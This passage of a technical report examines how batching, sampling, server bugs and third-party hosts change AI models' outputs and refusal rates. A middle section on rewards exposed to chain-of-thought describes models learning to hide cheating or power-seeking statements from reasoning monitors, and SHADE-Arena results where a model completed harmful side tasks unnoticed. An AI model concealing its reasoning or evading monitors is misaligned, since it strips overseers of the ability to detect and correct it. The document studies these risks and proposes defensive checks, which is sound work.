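Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 to be real changes in behavior. The scoring program had misjudged the other 46, for instance because the model refused both times but in different words. This lowers the estimated rate of real flips to about 0.16%, or one test in 600. It also weakens the comparison with capability, because the corrected rate is close to the uncorrected 0.14% for capability questions, and the paper gives no corrected rate for those. Such scoring errors are more likely with refusals, which can take many forms, than with multiple-choice answers.

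The difference between safety and capability disappeared in the second, broader study, where safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels across 15 models and 127,224 records. The direction of the flips was also reassuring on the whole, with 159 from compliance to refusal and 81 the other way. Flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training a model had received didn't predict its rate.

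The best predictor of label flips was how often a model's text changed between batch sizes, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a label can't flip unless the text changes. The measure is still useful because comparing texts doesn't require a judge. The study's other results are less certain than its size suggests, because it used text patterns to recognize refusals and nobody reviewed the flips by hand. If three quarters of the flips were scoring errors, as in the first study, the two-to-one lean toward refusal could also be an error.

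In the third study, Kadadekar kept the batch size at 8 and varied which other requests were in the batch. The study found no overall effect on safety, but it could only have detected a change of at least 4.7 percentage points, about thirty times the corrected rate from the first study. Kadadekar could confirm from the server logs that the requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases, which makes an effect even easier to miss. Of the 31 flips, 28 went toward unsafe answers, which is far too lopsided for chance and opposite to the direction in the second study. But 31 flips among 14,250 records is only 0.2%, so even if all of them had gone the same way, the refusal rate would barely have changed.

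The last study tested the cause of the label flips. Kadadekar took 55 items whose labels had flipped in the first study and reran them on an H100 GPU, once with standard vLLM and once in its batch-invariant mode. The standard mode produced 22 flips, all on safety prompts, and the batch-invariant mode produced none. Kadadekar chose these items because they were unstable, so 22 out of 55 is not the flip rate for ordinary prompts. Batch-invariant code should produce zero flips by definition, but the result rules out other explanations for the 22 flips, such as a fault in how the test sent its requests.

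Together the four studies give good evidence that batching can change a refusal, that it rarely does, and that the cause is the order in which numbers are added. They give little evidence of how large the effect is in models that people use today. The estimate of 0.16% depends on one person's reading of 63 answers from three very small models, which no second reader checked. None of the studies covers long reasoning. Kadadekar concludes that teams should check quantization first, because its effects are much larger. In Kadadekar's audit of quantized models, one model's refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points.

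### Random seeds and temperature

Most chat services pick tokens at random instead of using greedy decoding, which is another reason users get different answers. Larsen's December 2025 study tested 20 settings, combining five random seeds with four temperatures, and used an AI judge to sort the answers into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. At temperature 1, 19.6% of prompts got more than one verdict across the five seeds, compared with 9.5% at temperature 0.

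The second figure, 9.5%, is surprising because it is about sixty times Kadadekar's corrected estimate. The seed has no influence at temperature 0, so these changes must come from the arithmetic or the judge. Several differences between the studies would raise Larsen's figure. Larsen counted a move from refusal to partial compliance as a change, compared five runs instead of two, and used many borderline prompts, such as requests for song lyrics. Larsen also did not remove scoring errors by hand, and such errors made up 73% of the apparent flips in Kadadekar's sample. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report intermediate rates in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. Repeating greedy runs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters changed 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts, which they attribute to batching, and the changes nearly canceled out in the totals.

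When a service samples at temperature 1, batching adds little to the existing randomness. If it shifts the probability of a refusal from 50% to 51%, only one answer in a hundred changes. Repeating a test helps with batching noise as well as sampling noise, if the runs take place under different loads. Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority verdict over all 20 settings 92.4% of the time, the majority of three answers 95.0% and the majority of ten 97.8%. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt.

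### Testing the system that users get

Kadadekar mainly recommends testing refusals on the exact serving stack that customers will use, including the batch setting and code version. Many safety tests run prompts one at a time or in a single large batch on an otherwise empty server, conditions users rarely encounter. A more realistic test would send the harmful prompts and a set of ordinary questions through the production system, mixed with normal traffic, at both a quiet time and a busy one. Running the test in batch-invariant mode makes it repeatable, but the results reflect what users get only if production also runs in that mode.

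Comparisons between GPUs can go wrong for trivial reasons. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so when a comparison by Cooper and colleagues ran past midnight, the prompts changed. As a result, up to 37.6% of answers differed when they would otherwise have been identical. The researchers had to hold the date constant to measure the effect of the hardware.

The judge, a language model that grades the answers, is another source of variation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that people treat a judge's greedy decoding as repeatable, although the judge also runs in batches. Regrading the same saved answers shows how many verdicts change because of the judge alone.

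### When a published score changes

In one experiment, batching changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with little net effect on accuracy. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 grade-school math problems to two models under three different loads. For the 30-billion-parameter model, changing only the load altered the text of 790 answers and the final result of 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. If 33 results changed at random between right and wrong, accuracy would typically shift by about 0.4 percentage points, close to the observed change.

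The score was less stable in another experiment on grade-school math. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that up to 9.8% of results changed between runs on a busy server, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%.

| Test | What varied | Results that changed | Range of the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 30-billion-parameter model | Server load | 2.5% | 0.3 points |
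| Math, Llama-3.1-70B | Server load | 1.2% | 0.3 points |
| Math, model with about 62% accuracy | Server load between runs | up to 9.8% | 3.3 points |
| Simple classification, same study | Server load between runs | up to 1.5% | not reported |

The model in the third row was right only about 62% of the time, so it probably had many more problems that it could get either right or wrong. The classification tasks needed only short answers and were far more stable. By the same reasoning, batching is most likely to change a refusal rate when the test has few prompts, when many of them are borderline, or when the model reasons at length before it decides. It can also change the rate if most of the flips are in the same direction, as 28 of 31 were in Kadadekar's third study.

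A standard test with a few hundred clearly harmful requests and short refusals meets none of these conditions. At Kadadekar's corrected rate, 330 prompts would produce half a flip on average, and a single flip changes the score by 0.3 points. Even at the 2.39% rate of the most fragile of the 15 models, about eight labels would flip, which would change the score by 2.4 points if all of them went the same way. Batching is therefore a poor explanation for a drop of five or ten points in a published refusal rate on such a test.

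Variation from batching matters more when a result depends on a single prompt than when it is averaged over many. A researcher who reports that a model answered a dangerous request may be unable to get the same answer again, even with the same weights and temperature 0, and the company that receives the report may see only a refusal. An automatic test that blocks a release when any one of its prompts gets an unsafe answer can fail one day and pass the next. An attacker can also exploit the variation by repeatedly sending a borderline request at different times of day. In these cases, batch-invariant serving or a log of the original answer is more useful than a precise average.

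## System faults that the labs' own tests missed

Batching and rounding can change a model's answers even when the software works as intended, and bugs can cause further problems. In August and September 2025, three bugs on Anthropic's servers made some answers from its Claude models worse. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that the reward in some of their training runs could depend on the model's private reasoning, which both companies had meant to avoid. These were mistakes rather than deliberate efficiency choices, although some of the server bugs were in code meant to speed up generation.

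### Three overlapping bugs

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and each type needs its own optimized code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the company wants users to get equally good answers from every type of chip. The table combines InfoQ's account with Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

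| Bug | Models and dates in 2025 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | A wrong setting on TPU servers caused errors while the model was generating tokens |
| Token selection | Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests, August 26 to September 5; also Opus 3 | The server sometimes dropped the most probable token |

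The routing bug at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). On August 29, a routine change in how the company balanced the load between servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

Some users also got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, because routing was "sticky" and a conversation that started on the wrong server tended to stay there (Kellogg, 2025, *Anthropic full postmortem*). Kellogg presumes that the long-text servers ran a slightly differently trained model, in which case the affected users were getting answers from different weights.

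The output bug was easier to see. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer.

### How the most probable token disappeared

The token-selection bug began with a mismatch between two number formats. A server picks the next token at random from the most probable ones, typically keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 99%. To do this, it has to find the highest values in a list of many thousands. On TPUs, that list is spread over several chips.

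In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that handles lists of probabilities works in FP32, and a default compiler setting let some operations switch to FP32 for speed. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token were comparing different numbers.

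A simplified example shows how the top token can vanish. Suppose its probability is 0.4010, which BF16 rounds to 0.4004. One operation finds the highest probability in FP32 and gets 0.4010. The next operation works in BF16 and discards every token with a probability below that maximum. Since 0.4004 is less than 0.4010, it discards the top token too.

In late August 2025, the engineers deployed a rewrite that fixed the precision problem. They also removed the December workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a second fault, in an operation called approximate top-k.

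Approximate top-k finds the highest values in a list quickly without ranking the whole list. A common method divides the list into groups, keeps only the highest value in each group and ranks those. If the second and fifth most probable tokens are in the same group, the fifth is lost, which rarely matters. The most probable token can't be lost this way, because no other token in its group is more probable. With this method, a missing top token is therefore an error rather than an expected effect of the approximation.

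The error came from XLA, the compiler that translates programs into instructions for the TPU. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled operation sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. On the TPU, the outcome depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before and after this one and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

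Anthropic rolled back the change and sent the compiler's engineers an example of the error. It also replaced the approximate search with an exact one and moved some other operations to FP32. Exact search had once been too slow, but Anthropic found that it now caused only a small loss of efficiency and accepted that loss.

A server that drops the most likely token can change an answer even when the model assigns that token nearly all the probability, whereas ordinary rounding matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Dropping the first word of "I cannot" could turn a refusal into compliance, although the second choice may well be another way to refuse. Users and Anthropic reported worse answers, but the company published no refusal rates for the affected weeks, so the incident is not evidence of a measured safety failure.

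### Why the evaluations missed it

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also test it by hand and release it to a small group of users first. None of this caught the bugs in time. According to the company's explanation, quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*), the evaluations missed what users were reporting partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, so they often couldn't examine the answers that had gone wrong.

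A benchmark can also miss a bug because the drop in score is smaller than the margin of error. At the routing bug's initial rate of 0.8%, a test with 500 questions would send about four of them to the wrong server. If two of those answers changed from right to wrong, the score would fall by 0.4 points. For a model that gets 80% of the questions right, chance in which questions are chosen is enough to give a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. Even at the peak rate of 16%, the score would fall by only 1.6 points if a tenth of the misrouted answers became wrong. A test would miss the bug entirely if it ran on a separate server and bypassed the routing system that handles users' requests.

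The three bugs also made each other harder to identify, because they produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and the complaints didn't point to one cause. On September 9, Anthropic's incident log listed two bugs, both resolved, and described the first as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The account published eight days later listed three bugs and gave the 16% peak.

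Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, criticized the apparent absence of unit tests, which automatically check a single piece of code. Anthropic's published example of the compiler bug prints its results without checking them, so someone has to notice that they are wrong. Hearn is right that a benchmark is a roundabout way to find out whether a search returns the highest value in a list. But a simple unit test could easily have passed, because the bug appeared only on TPUs, at certain batch sizes and next to certain other operations. A better check would run in production and compare the fast search with an exact one on a small share of requests. It would work without a judge and without anyone reading users' conversations.

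Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places and better tools for investigating complaints. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether being able to use three kinds of chip was worth the trouble. Supporting several kinds is an efficiency choice because it lets a company use whatever computing power it can get, but the company must then check every change on every platform.

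More complaints followed in 2026, about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated product changes in March and April, one of which concerned how much effort the model put into reasoning. The changes affected different shares of users at different times, so people again reported very different symptoms. The model's weights were unaffected, so a test of the model alone could have found nothing wrong while users of the tool were getting worse results.

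### Rewards that could see the reasoning

Anthropic could undo the server bugs by rolling back the code, but a fault in training is harder to undo because it can change the weights.

The training faults concern the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Developers use other language models to read this text for signs that the model intends to cheat or cause harm. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend investing in this monitoring. They also warn that it may be fragile and advise developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

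One way to damage it is to let the reward depend on what the reasoning says. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the probability of everything the model wrote in an attempt, including its reasoning. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training favors reasoning that leads to good answers, whatever that reasoning mentions.

Suppose a model attempts a programming task twice and cheats both times by copying the expected test result into its code. Its reasoning mentions the shortcut in the first attempt but not in the second. A grader that sees only the code gives both attempts the same score, but one that also sees the reasoning might give the first 0.2 and the second 0.8. The average is 0.5, so the first attempt has an advantage of −0.3 and the second +0.3, and the update makes the model less likely to mention the shortcut in its reasoning. The model still cheats as much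 as before, but the cheating is harder to detect by reading its reasoning.

This happens only to the extent that the reasoning affects the grader's score. If confident-sounding reasoning scores higher, the model may learn to leave out statements of uncertainty.

Both companies have reported cases in which a grader could see text it wasn't supposed to see.

| Model | Share of training episodes affected | Known details |
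|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | below 0.01% | Mostly late in training, on requests for long reports about misuse |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, larger error | not stated separately | Same technical error as in Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | Computer use, office tasks and some science and math tasks |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | A grading model had access to the reasoning |

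### Anthropic's 8%

The Mythos figure comes from Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on the model. A technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in a number of training environments, the simulated tasks a model practices on. In some cases this code included preference models, which score how good an answer is, and the reasoning could easily influence those scores as well. Anthropic writes that it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on Mythos Preview's ability to reason about something, or keep it secret, without this showing in the text.

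Anthropic reviewed its environments before training and fixed many problems. But the review checked for tasks that a model could cheat on and rewards that didn't match the instructions. An environment can pass both checks and still send the grader too much text.

An earlier disclosure shows how hard the fault was to notice. In the system card for Opus 4.6, a report published with the model, Anthropic said that it had tried to avoid directly influencing the reasoning, and that an error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. The larger error had affected the same model, but Anthropic reported it only with Mythos Preview, so readers of the earlier system card would have thought the exposure was negligible.

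The available tests don't show whether the exposure did any harm. In one, Anthropic trained one model on Mythos Preview's reasoning about math problems and another on a paraphrase of that reasoning, and the paraphrase worked just as well. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview doesn't hide information in its choice of words, but it has little bearing on whether the reasoning omits anything, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out.

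SHADE-Arena is a more relevant test. In it, a model has to complete a harmful side task while a monitor watches. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it succeeded without being noticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Opus 4.6 had already shifted in the same direction. It mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had both been through the faulty training, but they were also more capable than their predecessors and differed from them in many other ways. Anthropic suggested two other causes for Opus 4.6's behavior: the model had learned from the reasoning of earlier models, and it sometimes wrote its thoughts into the visible answer, where graders were supposed to see them.

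A better test would compare tasks that the fault affected with tasks it didn't, as a reader of one of Redwood Research's posts hinted. The reward code had access to reasoning about office tasks but not about software engineering. If the exposure did damage, Mythos Preview's reasoning should be less informative on office tasks than on software. Since the two kinds of task differ anyway, researchers would have to make the same comparison in a model that the error didn't affect and check whether the gap is larger in Mythos Preview.

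### Redwood's criticism and OpenAI's disclosure

Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrustworthy AI systems safely, published the sharpest criticism. Its post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts the two errors as separate incidents and adds a third case, Claude Opus 4, in which the company apparently hadn't clearly decided whether to keep graders from seeing the reasoning. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first error so that the same thing couldn't happen again.

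Redwood is more worried about what the errors imply for later models than about the affected ones. Companies are handing more of their development work to AI systems, which may overlook such mistakes. A company that can't confirm that training went as planned can't fully trust its own safety tests. Redwood also says that Anthropic's safety case for these models didn't rely much on readable reasoning, so keeping the reasoning readable was not a top priority, and it doesn't consider the errors typical of Anthropic's safety work.

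In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system that automatically detects when a grader can see the reasoning, ran it on past training runs and found several cases where this had happened. Outside experts had been unable to detect the mistake from the models' behavior, and OpenAI had not known about it until it searched.

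OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood before publication. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the evidence that the damage was small:

- Graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning.
- A measure of how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training.
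- OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on that measure. It didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately let graders see the reasoning, and various properties of the reasoning didn't change. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the training of any released model had.

Redwood mostly accepted the conclusion. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewers would otherwise have had about deploying the models. These tests would have detected a large effect, and they found none.

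The remaining doubt is about rare statements. Redwood imagines that the model mentions a wish to gain power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and that the grader lowers the score only in those. The model could then learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stays the same, and an average measure of monitorability would hardly change. The affected grader was used in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, so this would involve 15 episodes in a million. (The review says 150 in a million, a multiplication error.) Redwood guesses that the whole training run may have contained ten trillion tokens, in which case these episodes would account for about 150 million. Using its larger share, Redwood considers it plausible that these episodes involved more training than almost any of the research on how quickly training degrades reasoning, though this is less certain with the corrected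 share.

OpenAI's comparison of graders can't rule this out. Two graders with slightly different instructions may disagree on 3% of answers even if neither sees the reasoning, so a change in 1% or 0.1% of the scores wouldn't be noticeable. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

Redwood gives a probability of about 3% that training made the models suppress statements about power-seeking or similar concerns. If it did, the models' reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action in progress. The greater loss would be early evidence that a model had bad goals. Redwood adds that its judgment depends on trusting OpenAI, and that it would not find the published evidence convincing if it assumed the company had selected that evidence to reassure readers.

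This reading seems right. OpenAI's tests suggest that severe, general damage is unlikely, and they are much stronger evidence than anything Anthropic has published about its own 8%. But they provide little evidence about rare behaviors, just as a stable average loss provides little about refusals.

### Other pressures on the reasoning

Redwood's reviewers think two mechanisms could easily threaten readable reasoning more than accidental grading does. First, companies train new models partly on the writing of older ones, so any habit of leaving things out can pass to the next generation. Second, a style rewarded in the final answers can spread to the reasoning, even if no grader sees the reasoning. Some training settings also affect readability, such as the KL penalty that led a model to omit its exploits in experiments by Golechha, Black and Bloom.

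OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) supports the view that the problem is broader. The researchers measured how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains, treating both as indirect signs of trouble. Better pre-training and some changes to the network's design improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and data written by other models could increase the second. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, though they call both measures imperfect. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its tests of unreleased models, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

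The damage may be partly repairable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for how much it helps to predict the model's own answer, which requires no monitor or human labels. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative about their answers, one of them because of training against a monitor, and it improved all three. It is less clear whether it would bring back the kind of rare statement Redwood worries about, since reasoning can predict an answer well without mentioning everything that led to it.

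### Two checks on the grader

Redwood proposes two simple checks that would catch most faults of this kind. The first is to take 100 random training episodes and read exactly what the grader received. If that includes the model's reasoning, there is a fault. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, the chance that a random sample of n episodes includes at least one affected episode is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

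| Share of episodes affected | Chance of catching it with 100 samples |
|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the smaller Opus 4.6 error) | 1% |

A team would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarest fault at least once. That is too many for people to read, but a program could search the grader's inputs for passages copied from the reasoning. Sampling separately from each environment would also help, because a fault may affect every episode in one environment and still be rare overall. Redwood suggests looking more closely at the end of training, where the smaller Opus 4.6 error was concentrated and where training may have more influence on the finished model. The person reading the samples also has to know that reasoning visible to the grader is a fault, which may not have been clear to everyone at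 Anthropic.

The second check tests whether the reward actually depends on the reasoning. A program takes a finished episode, changes the reasoning, leaves the rest alone and computes the reward again:

effect of the reasoning = reward with the original reasoning − reward with the altered reasoning

If ordinary code that always gives the same result computes the reward, any difference in score proves that the code uses the reasoning. If a language model assigns the reward, the score may vary even for the same version, so the program has to grade each version many times. If repeated scores on a ten-point scale typically vary by one point, detecting an average effect of 0.1 points would take about 800 gradings of each version. In one of Redwood's scenarios, the reasoning shifts the score by one point 1% of the time. That is an average effect of 0.01 points, which would take about 80,000 gradings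 of each version to detect.

Each check can catch faults that the other misses. Reading the grader's inputs shows whether they include the reasoning, even if the reasoning hasn't yet affected a score. Changing the reasoning can reveal a dependence that people reading the inputs might miss, such as when the reward code computes something from the reasoning without passing the text on. But this works only if the change involves something that affects the score. For example, swapping one math explanation for another wouldn't expose a grader whose scores change only when the reasoning mentions gaining power.

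Redwood estimates that one person could have noticed the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to catch faulty environments before training would take a couple of weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, and Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. Still, the checks take little effort compared with a training run, and OpenAI's automatic search of its past runs shows that a company can apply the same idea on a large scale.

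## One model name, many hosts

Anthropic could fix its server bugs because it controlled the weights and the servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer usually runs only one of the many services that offer it. Other companies, called hosts, run the same weights on their own machines and sell access under the same name. Each host makes its own efficiency choices, so a safety score for "the model" may not describe the system a particular customer uses.

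### How hosted copies come to differ

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) studied 29 hosts in the last quarter of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a service that routes requests to them. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models were available from 23 of the 29. Listed prices for popular models were mostly within 5% of the developer's own, but speed, maximum text length, supported interfaces and error messages varied much more. The researchers therefore treat each hosted copy as a separate service, defined by the model, the host and the time of measurement. They don't claim that the hosts ran identical weights or gave equally good answers. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that the choice of host matters.

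To offer a model, a host downloads the weights, picks a number format that suits its chips and loads the model into a serving program such as vLLM. The host also needs a prompt template, which adds markers showing where each message begins and ends. A wrong marker can stop a model from refusing, probably because the model learned to refuse in conversations that used the right ones. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) reports a test in which one set of markers produced 65 refusals and another produced none.

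Hosts can also add filters, which are separate programs that block requests or answers. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, note that Microsoft's Azure filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's own service does not apply that filter. If an application drops the oldest text to fit a host's shorter length limit, it may drop the safety instructions at the start of the conversation. Many commercial services also cap answers at 80 to 150 tokens to save time or money, according to *BioRefusalAudit*, so safety tests that allow long answers may not reflect how those services behave.

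Many researchers and companies reach hosts through a router such as OpenRouter, which chooses a host for each request unless the user names one. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests on one host and 75% on another. If the router sends 70% of a test's harmful requests to the first host and 30% to the second, the measured refusal rate is 89%, which is wrong for both hosts.

### Connecting a safety score to a running system

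A 2026 review, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, examined public documentation from seven developers and six hosts. It asked whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the system that users reach, which would require three things:

- The evaluation identifies the exact version tested.
- The service shows which version is answering.
- The provider explains which changes in behavior lead to a new evaluation or limit what the old one still covers.

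None of the 13 providers met all three criteria.

The review also reports four small tests of its own on model behavior. One looked at answers that steer the user toward something safer without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. Another found that behavior varied between endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) offering DeepSeek V3. A third found differences between languages within a single deployment. The last repeated the same prompts over 30 days and found that behavior varied over time, despite settings meant to give identical answers.

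The review presents these tests as illustrations and states that they can't identify what caused the differences. The DeepSeek V3 endpoints could have differed in number format, template, filter or model version. Batching alone can change answers at temperature 0, so the 30-day result doesn't prove that anyone changed the system. Repeating each prompt many times within an hour would show how much variation to expect from an unchanged system.

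Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the documentation of nine developers and seven hosts. No developer gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model being served was the one in its safety report. Among the hosts, only Together AI published the number format of each model. It listed OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as running in 4-bit MXFP4, while Groq offered the same weights without giving the format.

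Even a developer's own model name can cover many versions. The name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months. Hosts also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon planned to keep it available until September.

### Math scores from 37% to 93%

In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 math competition. It ran the test 32 times on each host with reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons, set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the median scores before and after some hosts made fixes.

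| Host | First results | August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

The test has 30 problems, so Parasail was only one problem behind the leaders. Azure's gap of four problems came from an old version of vLLM that always used medium effort, regardless of the setting requested. Azure's score rose to 93.3% after its engineers fixed this. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its low score, although it advertises that they keep their original accuracy.

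Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found similar problems. After it released K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores, many of them caused by wrong sampling settings. Moonshot then enforced two of these settings in its own service, a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, whenever the model reasons. It later found a large gap between the scores from its own service and those from an outside host on another benchmark, and further tests showed such gaps were widespread. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* warns that users can't tell whether a poor result comes from the model or from the way a host runs it.

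Moonshot responded by releasing the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks for hosts, with Kimi K2.6. A host first has to show that it enforces the right settings. Two checks test whether it processes images correctly. Another uses AIME 2025, because long answers reveal cache bugs and rounding damage that short tests miss. The remaining two test whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in the right format, and whether it can complete programming tasks. All six take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also promises a public leaderboard of hosts and gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before users do.

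These comparisons measure capability, tool use or quality of service, but not refusals. A host could pass every check and still serve a less safe model, because rounding can change refusals without changing ordinary quality scores. Adding a refusal test would take little compute. The AIME check generates 960 answers of up to 98,304 tokens each, while answering 330 harmful requests at 500 tokens each would take 165,000 tokens, fewer than two maximum-length AIME answers use.

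### Gibberish that came from the host

The clearest evidence that a host can change a model's safety-relevant behavior is about whether the model's reasoning is readable. The NeurIPS 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that DeepSeek R1 and two other open models often wrote nonsense in their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. If this were a property of the models, it would be a serious problem for monitoring.

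The blogger nostalgebraist suspected a badly configured host and, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran the R1 experiment with the original code, changing only the host, from Targon to Novita. The model answered 100 hard science questions three times each, and GPT-4o rated how illegible its reasoning was.

| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (lower is better) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
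| Share of answers judged correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Share of answers judged incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On Targon, 60 of roughly 300 answers had an illegibility score of 7 or higher, and 42 of those 60 were wrong. No answer from Novita scored above 5. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. So the gibberish doesn't seem to have been a private shorthand that helped the model think better than it would have in readable text.

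Both hosts appear to have used FP8, so the name of the number format doesn't explain the difference. Nobody has identified what was wrong at Targon. The new results convinced the paper's author that bad hosting had contaminated the R1 experiment. The author also said the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions, but still thinks illegible reasoning may sometimes be useful to a model. The rerun didn't test the other two models.

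### Refusals and the access path

For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 requests for help with protein research, in groups of three that set the same task for a harmless, a borderline and a potentially dangerous protein. In May 2026, they gave each request to 19 models five times. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

After adjusting for task type and risk level, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 77.6). Weidener and colleagues attribute this difference more to the access path than to the weights. They use "access path" to mean everything between the user's request and the answer, including filters that run before or after the model.

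The paper's main evidence is that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models were labeled "safety policy". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark automatically gives that label to any answer blocked by a filter. The filter messages are more informative, because on 15 additional requests that any safe model should refuse, every refusal from Anthropic's models was a filter message instead of text written by the model.

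A test of different system prompts gave similar evidence. Changing the system prompt shifted the overall refusal rates of two Claude models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. A filter that ignores the system prompt could explain the small shifts in the Claude models, but so could training the models to refuse firmly.

The benchmark can't separate these explanations, because it compares different models and never the same weights on two hosts. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, for example, the refusal rate for the harmless requests rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. Either new weights or a stricter filter could have caused the increase. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to test the parts of the service separately.

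An unreliable host could also appear safe in such scores. In the test with 15 dangerous requests, the scoring program counted an empty reply as a refusal, and Li and colleagues found that some hosts return an empty reply marked as successful when a request fails.

### Two routes to one Gemini model

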